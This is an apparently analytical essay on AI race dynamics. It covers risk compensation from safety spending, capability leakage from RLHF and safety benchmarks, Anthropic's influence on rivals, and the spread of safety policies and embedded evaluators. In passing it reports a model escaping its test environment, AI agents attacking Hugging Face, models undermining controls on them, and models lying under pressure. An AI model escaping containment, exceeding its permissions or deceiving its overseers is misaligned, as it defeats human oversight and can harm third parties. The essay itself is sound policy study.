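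Subsidizing the developer that fears a disaster more is often the wrong choice, because its less worried competitor spends less on safety when it falls behind. If the less worried developer gets the subsidy instead, it feels less pressure to take risks, and the more worried one doesn't cut its own safety spending as much to catch up. This result may not hold for a developer that cares only about safety, because every developer in the model also wants to win.

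These results make it hard to justify general support for a company merely because it seems more careful than its rivals. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the work, suggests that conditional support would probably be much better, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit.

### How much does faster racing give back?

Gan quantifies risk compensation by raising the share of computing power that all three racing developers spend on safety research above its normal 5%, then calculating how fast they choose to race.

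Developers race faster because safety research has removed some of the danger that made delay worthwhile. To see how much risk this adds, we can use Gan's formulas to calculate what the risk would have been if capability research had stayed at its usual 50%.

| Safety share | Capability research when racing | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Actual risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
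| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% would reduce the risk by 29 percentage points if the developers didn't speed up. Because they do, the risk falls by 21 points, about three-quarters as much.

Better techniques have a similar effect to larger safety budgets. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept to their old speed. Instead, they raise capability research to 61% of their computing power, and the risk is 66%. For improvements of 25% to 100%, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction. Developers under a common rule that maximises their joint profit also speed up. With the 25% improvement, they raise capability research from 0.06% to 0.22% of their computing power, but their risk still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%.

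The response could be weaker in reality. When the safety share is 25%, the developers put the other 75% of their computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. They can do this only because Gan leaves out the revenue they would lose in the meantime. A real company needs revenue to pay its bills, which would limit how far it could speed up.

The source of the computing power used for safety also matters. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), considers a single developer that can take this computing power from either customers or capability research. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share and development slows down. A rule requiring the developer to take it from capability research would make it harder to compensate for the added safety by racing, while a rule that only set a minimum safety share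 would still allow this.

### Do safeguards bring releases forward?

A frontier safety policy can bar a company from releasing a dangerous model until its protections are good enough, so finishing the protections sooner lets the company release the model sooner. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with its new weapons classifiers in May 2025, its policy barred it from deploying a model that needed such protections without them. In November 2026, Anthropic made the length of its training delay depend partly on its safety progress.

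In these examples, safeguards influenced a company's schedule, but that is only weak evidence of harmful extra risk-taking. The policy that let Anthropic release the model with classifiers would have held back a dangerous model without them. The safeguard backfired only if the protected model was more dangerous than whatever Anthropic would have released instead, and a release date is not enough to establish that.

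GLM-5.3 is a more worrying case, because anyone who downloads its weights can remove its refusals. If the two weeks of testing and safety work before release made Z.ai more comfortable about publishing the weights, some of that comfort was misplaced. Z.ai would then have overestimated a safeguard, which can be very harmful in Trammell's model.

Trammell also suggests that training on human feedback may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models, because it made the models more reliable. This is conjecture, and it is hard to separate from the commercial explanation, since companies would have wanted to release more useful chatbots even without any concern about safety.

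Some safety work has the opposite effect because it makes a danger easier to see. The commenter who doubted that companies were holding back also argued that much technical safety research gives developers a shared and more accurate picture of the risk, which protects against an unusually optimistic company going ahead when the others would not. This argument fits OpenAI's decision to pause frontier training in August 2026 after it found that a model had escaped its test environment.

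*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives a little evidence against strong compensation. In its online experiment, players did not take significantly more risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 60% instead of 90%. The difference was larger for a group added later with a maximum of 10%, but it was not statistically significant after the first round. People might therefore respond only to large safety improvements. However, the players risked only their own winnings.

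### How much of the gain survives?

The models can be compared by the share of the direct safety gain that remains after developers have responded.

| Model | Improvement | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, no limit on capability (k = 1) | Safety work doubles from 2 to 4 | None, and total risk rises |
| One developer, capability limit of 3 (k = 1) | Safety work rises from 2 to 12 | 55% |
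| Safety-performance tradeoff, careful companies | Small shared breakthrough | Possibly none |
| Safety-performance tradeoff, careful companies | Breakthrough large enough to reach the performance boundary | Some |
| Gan's race | Safety share rises from 5% to 25% | 74% |
| Gan's race | Safety research becomes 25% to 100% more productive | 66% to 74% |
| Two firms and a rising safety threshold | Faster safety progress | Possibly more than all, if the firms stop racing |

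Gan's figures are the most useful for a shared technique because they account for both competition and the developers' own fear of a catastrophe. They depend on an assumed race, but they roughly agree with studies of risk compensation in other fields, where more than half of the benefit usually remains. The worst results occur only when developers are holding back a great deal and the technique makes even their most powerful systems safer.

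Sharing a safety technique can still be worthwhile even if developers cancel much of the gain by taking extra risks. In the earlier example, five developers each have an independent risk of 10%, and the technique reduces a developer's risk to 8%. If only the inventor uses it and takes no extra risks, total risk falls by 1.3 percentage points. If all five use it and each cancels a third of the gain, total risk falls by 4.5 points. Sharing the technique does more good than keeping it private unless the five developers each cancel about 80% of the gain or more.

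## How much does a safety-focused developer speed up AI capabilities?

Safety work can also raise total risk without anyone choosing to take more risk. Methods that researchers invent to make models safer may make them more powerful too, an effect called capability leakage. Critics of safety-focused companies further argue that a careful company building frontier models gives its rivals one more competitor to outrun. Either effect can occur without the other. A university group that never sells a model can publish a method that speeds up every developer, and a company can intensify the race by releasing a better chatbot even if its safety research does nothing to advance capabilities.

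### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The main example of leakage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers helped to develop and every large developer now uses. In early 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT results showed that a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way performed as well as a model with 175 billion parameters without the training. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* concluded that the result should interest even people who cared only about capabilities.

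Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers have to build a basic solution before they can study how it fails, and that more ambitious proposals need the same components. He also thought companies would have gained most of the commercial benefit anyway, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

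Christiano added that avoiding the method would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and investment would have arrived later and more abruptly. He expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems that were close to dangerous. At that point he would rather see training runs already cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because spending could still grow very quickly from the lower level.

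Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, because only Anthropic had a comparable system for training with human feedback, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind described its own version in 2022, but by then it had hired Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger effort to apply the method to language models.

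Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded for other reasons: it was a conversational assistant, anyone could try it, and the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that a version trained only on examples of good conversations would have done about as well. He cited comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained on written demonstrations and the other with human feedback, in which the second was only modestly better. These comparisons don't cleanly isolate the effect of human feedback, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

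Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, as an example of a chatbot trained without human feedback. It became notorious in February 2023 for its hostility towards users, and he judged it commercially unviable. But his account of the training came from another forum member's guess. The example is more useful as a reminder that a model's average score on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how it behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it.

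Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano then estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money went more directly into dangerous research than most AI investment and allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more.

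These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, not for human feedback, the method used to train it. Habryka credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so its share would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a substitute would have worked, so his estimate for human feedback would be much smaller than his one to four weeks for the release.

Christiano had hoped to build on human feedback with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He also conceded that these methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so safety researchers could have worked on something else until companies adopted human feedback. If he is right, the early development of human feedback sped up AI only a little but also achieved less for safety than he had planned.

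### When a safety score measures capability

Leakage is hard to notice if the test of a model's safety also rewards general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often safety tests do this. The title is the paper's term for presenting an improvement in capability as progress in safety.

The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning and converted them to a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100%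 means one is the reverse of the other.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
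| Resists automated jailbreaks | TAP | −42.8% |
| Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability, so a company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety test report its correlation with general capability, and that developers claim progress in safety only when safety has improved more than capability.

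Small choices in scoring can change the result a lot. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of two common measures of calibration, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and the other had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so it mostly tracks ability when used to compare different models.

These correlations show that more capable models do better on certain safety tests. They do not measure leakage directly, because they do not show that safety research made the models more capable. But they do show how leakage could go unnoticed, since a safety team trying to raise its TruthfulQA score may end up doing ordinary capability research. The negative correlations are a reason to fund separate safety work, because more capable models did worse on flattery and weapons knowledge.

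Later research supports the general warning but makes single correlations look less reliable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests for AI agents, including one in which models judge whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. The score's correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 when it counted correct judgements of both safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it counted only how many safe records the model recognised as safe. The second figure was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, and it fell as they added more. By that standard, the 26 models in *Safetywashing* are a fairly small sample.

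Different tests of the same safety property may give conflicting results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and often found only weak agreement between safety tests that shared a label. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. In 2024, Ren and colleagues had criticised Google DeepMind for presenting one version of BBQ as a safety measure. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result companies reported for new commercial models.

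Researchers can design tests that avoid the problem. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated honesty from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. For agents, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes early evidence from several tests that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer, or use a rising safety score as proof that its safety research is separate from its capability research.

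### Should researchers publish how models work?

Interpretability research could also speed up capabilities, because people who understand how a model works may see how to build a better one. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes an example. Most language models use attention, a mechanism that compares each word with the others in a text, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. In December 2022 researchers proposed a different design, H3, whose computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. They had drawn on Anthropic's research into induction heads, parts of a model that recognise a repeated pattern and continue it. The researchers who developed Hyena, a later design that built on H3, also credited Anthropic's research.

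Commenters replied that no improvement credited to interpretability had lasted in the most capable models. That is less clear now that Nvidia and IBM have released models that use Mamba, a later design partly based on H3. But Anthropic's research gave the H3 team an insight into only one memory task, and the team did the rest of the work, so Anthropic probably doesn't deserve much credit for Mamba's success.

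Some critics of open publication argue that a general discovery about models will mostly help capabilities research, because more people work on it and its problems are easier. They suggest that researchers focus on narrower questions, such as what a model values, or share sensitive findings only with people who promise not to use them to build stronger models.

Defenders of publication argue that if developers already know many ways to improve a model, one more may add little, while a single workable way to align a model could be extremely valuable. They also warn that secrecy would hold back a young field that needs newcomers. How much a publication helps rivals depends a lot on the finding. A method for catching one model's lies gives a rival little help in designing its next system, whereas a theory of why some designs learn faster would be immediately useful.

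### A careful company at the frontier

Christiano thought a better argument against his work than leakage from human feedback was that safety-minded people had helped train language models at all. This argument applies more strongly to a safety-focused company that sells such models.

Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the field, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in weighing this against its greater influence over rivals. He rejects the idea that a race to the top means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He also writes that Anthropic has several times given up a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He doesn't estimate how much the company has accelerated AI. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. Because he has a low opinion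 of current safety standards, he doesn't think the improvement in practices is worth the race to superintelligence.

Critics say a safety-focused developer speeds up AI in several ways. It raises money from investors, and its success persuades its rivals' investors to spend more. Its reputation for safety attracts talented people who would refuse to work on capabilities at OpenAI or Google. Each strong model it releases gives competitors a reason to release theirs sooner and test them less. In 2023 one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had already brought powerful AI forward by three to five months, mainly by leading OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier.

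Anthropic's defenders reply that one more competitor adds little pressure to a crowded race, and that other companies would have taken its customers and investors. They also argue that releasing a product earlier doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for three months, its researchers would have kept working on GPT-4, so the delay to powerful AI would have been much shorter than three months. An early release also alerts legislators sooner.

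This defence is more convincing for 2026, when many companies have the money and skill to build strong models, than for early 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic had few serious competitors. But if someone else would have built the models Anthropic built, someone else might have done much of its safety research too. The defence therefore works only if the replacement would have developed models just as fast but done less for safety. That is plausible if the replacement was a company founded only to make money, but not if Anthropic's researchers had stayed at OpenAI and continued their safety work there.

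Critics also used to argue that a company dependent on investors would oppose any real slowdown. Amodei's calls in 2026 for legal limits on the pace of AI development count against this, though he made them after Anthropic had become a leading AI developer.

*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* notes that a company can make the race worse without making it faster. Suppose OpenAI would build the first dangerously powerful system on the same date with or without Anthropic. OpenAI could stop for six months to fix a problem if it had a year's lead, but might feel unable to if Anthropic were only weeks behind. In a 2024 forum debate, *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, one participant said OpenAI might invest less in alignment because its lead had shrunk, but also credited Anthropic's position at the frontier with improving OpenAI's alignment research and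 commitments.

### Did rivals speed up in response?

AI companies respond to one another's releases. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within ten weeks Google had announced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft had put a chatbot into Bing. Cases where Anthropic clearly caused this kind of rush are much harder to find.

Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but did not offer it to the public until March 2023. This decision, its earliest, is evidence against the view that Anthropic sped up AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, so Anthropic's restraint did not prevent a race over chatbots. A critic could answer that OpenAI hurried because it knew a competitor was working on one. If so, Anthropic's presence as a competitor added pressure even while it held Claude back.

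OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. That is far too little time to build a model, so Anthropic can at most have influenced the release date. Its influence on rivals' later training plans could be larger, but would be hard to see from outside.

A company can also speed up its rivals directly if they train on its models' answers. Security researchers suspected Z.ai of training GLM-5.2 on answers from OpenAI's model as well as Anthropic's, so Z.ai would still have had a strong model to copy if Anthropic had never existed.

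By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were complaining about the competitive pressure. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called on companies to coordinate a slowdown. His appeal is evidence that competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone, but it doesn't show how much of the pressure comes from Anthropic.

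### When does the speed-up outweigh the benefits?

Suppose a developer adds *a* percentage points to total risk by making powerful AI arrive sooner, and removes *b* points through everything else it does, such as publishing safety techniques. Total risk then falls by *b* − *a* points, or rises if *a* is larger than *b*.

Gan's race model can supply a rough value for a. At racing speed, the value of a month (V, the cumulative hazard that a month's delay avoids) is 0.083 if the risk of catastrophe is 75% and 0.017 if the risk is 25%. If the industry instead arrives m months earlier, and each of those months adds the same hazard, then

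a = (1 − P) × (1 − e^(−Vm))

where P is the risk without the speed-up. One month adds about 2.0 points to a risk of 75% and 1.3 points to a risk of 25%.

The other inputs below are hypothetical. The favourable case has a short speed-up, a less dangerous world and large benefits from the developer's other work, and the unfavourable case has the opposite.

| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---:|---:|
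| Months by which powerful AI arrives earlier | 0.5 | 4 |
| Risk without the speed-up | 25% | 75% |
| Points added by the speed-up (a) | 0.6 | 7.1 |
| Points removed by the developer's other effects (b) | 4 | 2 |
| Net reduction in total risk (b − a) | 3.4 | −5.1 |

To find out which input matters most, we can swap them between the cases one at a time.

| Input taken from the other case | Net reduction, favourable case | Net reduction, unfavourable case |
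|---|---:|---:|
| Length of the speed-up | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| Risk without the speed-up | 3.0 | −2.9 |
| Points removed by other effects | 1.4 | −3.1 |

Only the length of the speed-up changes whether the developer raises or lowers total risk. The developer breaks even at a speed-up of about 3.2 months in the favourable case and one month in the unfavourable case. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT would be below both limits. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would be above the one-month limit, and the top of his range would also be above the 3.2-month limit. But both estimates concern a single product, and nobody has a good estimate for the whole effect of a company like Anthropic.

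The length of the speed-up affects the answer most, partly because it varies eightfold between the cases, while b only doubles. If people disagreed about whether b was 0 or 10 points, b could matter just as much. Gan's estimate of the value of a month is for the takeoff period, when AI is already automating its own development. Speeding up AI by a month years earlier might add less risk.

The speed-up could even reduce risk. If researchers learned nothing about safety in the extra time that slower progress would give them, the industry would only spend longer running dangerous systems, and *a* would be negative. People who expect little progress in safety research before more powerful models exist, as Christiano partly does, therefore have less reason to worry about acceleration than people who expect researchers to use the extra time well.

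### Would publishing everything slow the race?

Gan finds that sharing all capability discoveries would slow the field down, even if sharing a single useful one speeds it up. If every developer published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would all choose to go as slowly as they would under a common rule.

When developers share their findings, extra research no longer improves a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize, since its rivals advance by as much as it does. Sharing also makes each developer take more of the danger into account. Suppose three developers keep their findings private, and one does enough extra research to arrive a month earlier. It gains the whole month but adds only a third of the hazard that would result if all three arrived a month earlier. If they share their findings, the same research brings all three forward by a third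 of a month and still adds a third of the hazard. The developer then faces the same tradeoff between time and danger as the whole industry.

In Gan's main example, capability research would then fall to the same tiny share of computing power as under the unlimited common rule. A single leaked discovery does not cause this slowdown. Everyone who can use it benefits, but they can keep their next discovery private, so they still have a reason to race.

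The result depends on developers publishing immediately. In Gan's contest, a developer that kept a three-month head start over two otherwise equal rivals would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 39%. So developers that could delay publication by a few months would still have a reason to hurry.

It also depends on complete publication. A company could publish its minor findings, keep its best one secret, and use everything its rivals had shared. Gan does not assume that companies would share everything without enforcement, and outsiders would struggle to prove that a company was holding something back. The model also keeps the number of developers fixed, so it leaves out a way that even complete openness could do harm: published findings might help new and less careful companies reach the frontier.

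Gan acknowledges foreign rivals as a further limit but does not model them. If American companies published everything and slowed down, Chinese developers could use the findings without publishing their own or slowing down. The Trump administration makes this argument against a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury official as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". American companies could try to share findings only with one another, but they would then have to stop discoveries known to thousands of employees at several companies from leaking abroad.

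## Do voluntary policies and staff moves carry safety standards between developers?

A developer can influence its rivals without sharing discoveries if its way of working attracts the employees and customers they all want. This is the mechanism behind the race to the top, which Amodei describes mainly through hiring. When a candidate with several offers chooses Anthropic because of a practice it is known for, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

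A rival gains from copying a practice if the people it would otherwise lose are worth more to it than the practice costs. If it would lose ten researchers a year and values each at $3 million, it would copy a practice that cost $20 million a year but not one that cost $50 million. Cheap practices that recruits can see should therefore spread further than expensive or hidden ones, and companies that recruit from a different pool should hardly respond. Williams and colleagues add other commercial reasons to be careful. A trusted company may win customers and partners more easily, have more say in new government rules, and suffer less damage to its reputation after an accident.

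### What would count as evidence?

To confirm Amodei's account, one would want a named practice, candidates who turned down a particular company over it, and a change at that company before any government asked for one. Amodei names no practices or companies. He has seen far more of these hiring decisions than outsiders have, but he also has a stake in the conclusion. A company may also become interested in a practice without adopting it.

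Developers could also become more alike without copying a leader. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach points out that pressure from regulators could explain why rival companies have similar safety policies. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that competition to release new models itself gives companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. If he is right, much of the improvement would have happened without a safety-focused company.

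*Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition can make models safer. When OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that users could not fully trust, a fix by either company would have put pressure on the other to find one quickly. But the essay argues that this pressure does not guarantee that every company acts safely, because several can improve while one remains dangerous to everyone.

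### Who published a safety policy, and when?

Frontier safety policies provide the longest record of a practice moving between developers. Anthropic published one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The companies were to publish them by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so that month.

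METR's list from December 2025 has twelve companies, one fewer than Williams and colleagues' count, because it leaves out Shanghai AI Lab.

After Anthropic published its safety policy, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own before the Seoul promise, and the other nine companies on METR's list did so afterwards. Meta published its policy 17 months after Anthropic but met the governments' deadline, so the promise explains its timing better than Anthropic's example does. The same is probably true of Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, which compete less directly with Anthropic for staff.

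By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published the policy they promised. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed in Seoul, had still not published a full policy by July 2026.

Anthropic also deserves only part of the credit for the idea. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try one. If Anthropic had declined, METR might have persuaded another company a little later. But three companies had already written such policies when the governments in Seoul asked for them, so some of Anthropic's influence may have reached Meta and the others through those governments.

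### Does a published policy mean a strong one?

METR's comparison of the twelve policies shows which parts spread most widely.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---:|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
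| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company included accountability and a way to change the policy, neither of which has to burden a company much. Between three and five companies left out each of the elements that could stop a product or require especially thorough testing. These counts don't measure how strict each element is. The policies also cover different dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all address AI that automates AI research, while Meta's policy covers only hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Nvidia's includes unlawful discrimination, which is a real harm but a different kind of problem.

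For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. For safety policies, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. xAI (now part of SpaceXAI) has a published policy and received a D. Z.ai and Alibaba have none and received a D-, only one step lower, largely because of Chinese regulation.

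The panel criticized xAI for having no procedure that connected a breach of a danger threshold to the decision to release a model, OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind for leaving it unclear who could stop a release that executives wanted. These companies had adopted the format of a safety policy without giving anyone reliable power to enforce it.

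Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, only Meta's overall grade rose, from D to D+. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba kept the same grades, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. If good practice were steadily raising standards at other developers, the lower grades should have risen towards Anthropic's. A one-step change in an average of seven people's opinions means little, but xAI and DeepSeek both dropped from D to F. The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the commitments companies made that autumn.

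Some of the most demanding promises have also weakened. METR found that eight policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, set conditions for halting development. By July 2026, all four companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Weaker standards can spread too. Within six months of Anthropic adding a broad clause that let it loosen safeguards, Google DeepMind and OpenAI added narrower ones, although they may have reached the idea separately.

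### Outside evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents and assess how it trained its models. Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI on the same day, 12 September. His promise is unusually direct evidence of one developer influencing another, because he was responding to a specific commitment.

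The commitment had other causes too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) places Altman's pledge in the aftermath of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which had drawn public attention to catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Google and Meta, had also already given outside evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A few weeks after the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House accord, which called for independent auditors or evaluators.

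Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work, and named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, just over two months after Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI moved much faster than Meta, which took 17 months to publish a safety policy, but gave its evaluators less than Altman had promised.

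| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | Continuing | Four months |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected resources for agreed questions |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The details about Anthropic come from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its team's work at OpenAI, where the team will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. The other pilots are even narrower. In one, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*,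 Transluce staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests.

Access to employees is the main point of dispute. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's staff, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. She argues that talking to employees helps evaluators find things they have missed. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

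OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible, but does not think the programme meets Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. If OpenAI was following the accord's standard, Anthropic's example had less effect than the timing suggests.

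Employee-like access doesn't guarantee that an evaluator is useful. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. A bank can't send its supervisor away, which weakens Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks more generally whether the industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company currently winning the race.

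The first results partly support both sides. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out within a month of the team's start, and according to NPR it raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could speed up other developers. The redactions made Anthropic's safety claims harder to check, and outsiders can't easily tell how many of them were necessary.

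More evaluators are likely to start work soon. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. That requirement may bring in companies that Anthropic's example would never have persuaded, though auditors may have much less access than employees.

### When safety researchers change employers

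Staff who move between developers can also spread safety practices, though this leaves less of a public record than policies and evaluators do. They know which methods failed and how their team made the successful ones work. Dario Amodei, who had been vice-president of research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted a stronger focus on safety. They brought their experience of training models on human feedback with them.

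OpenAI lost more safety researchers in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led its research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and the company dissolved their team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic to continue similar work. Sutskever co-founded another AI developer, Safe Superintelligence. In February 2026 OpenAI in turn hired its new head of preparedness, who oversees its work on catastrophic risks, from Anthropic.

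In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff over two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. This fits Amodei's claim that Anthropic wins recruits its rivals want. But the figures don't separate safety researchers from other staff or show why people moved. Anthropic was growing quickly and had fewer people to lose, so a large imbalance could arise even if candidates cared only about pay and prospects.

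The same success in hiring can raise total risk by concentrating careful people at one company. Suppose a careless developer has 10 safety researchers and a careful one has 40. Suppose also that the two developers' risks are independent, and that each risk is 40% divided by the square root of the developer's number of safety researchers, so each extra researcher reduces risk by less than the one before.

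| Move | Careless developer's risk | Careful developer's risk | Total risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody moves | 12.6% | 6.3% | 18.2% |
| Five join the careful developer | 17.9% | 6.0% | 22.8% |
| Five join the careless developer | 10.3% | 6.8% | 16.4% |

When five researchers leave the careless developer for the careful one, the careless developer loses half its team, while the careful developer's risk hardly changes because it already had many researchers. The move could still reduce total risk if the researchers did better work in their new jobs and their old employer adopted it. In this example, their published work would have to lower the careless developer's risk from 17.9% to below about 13%.

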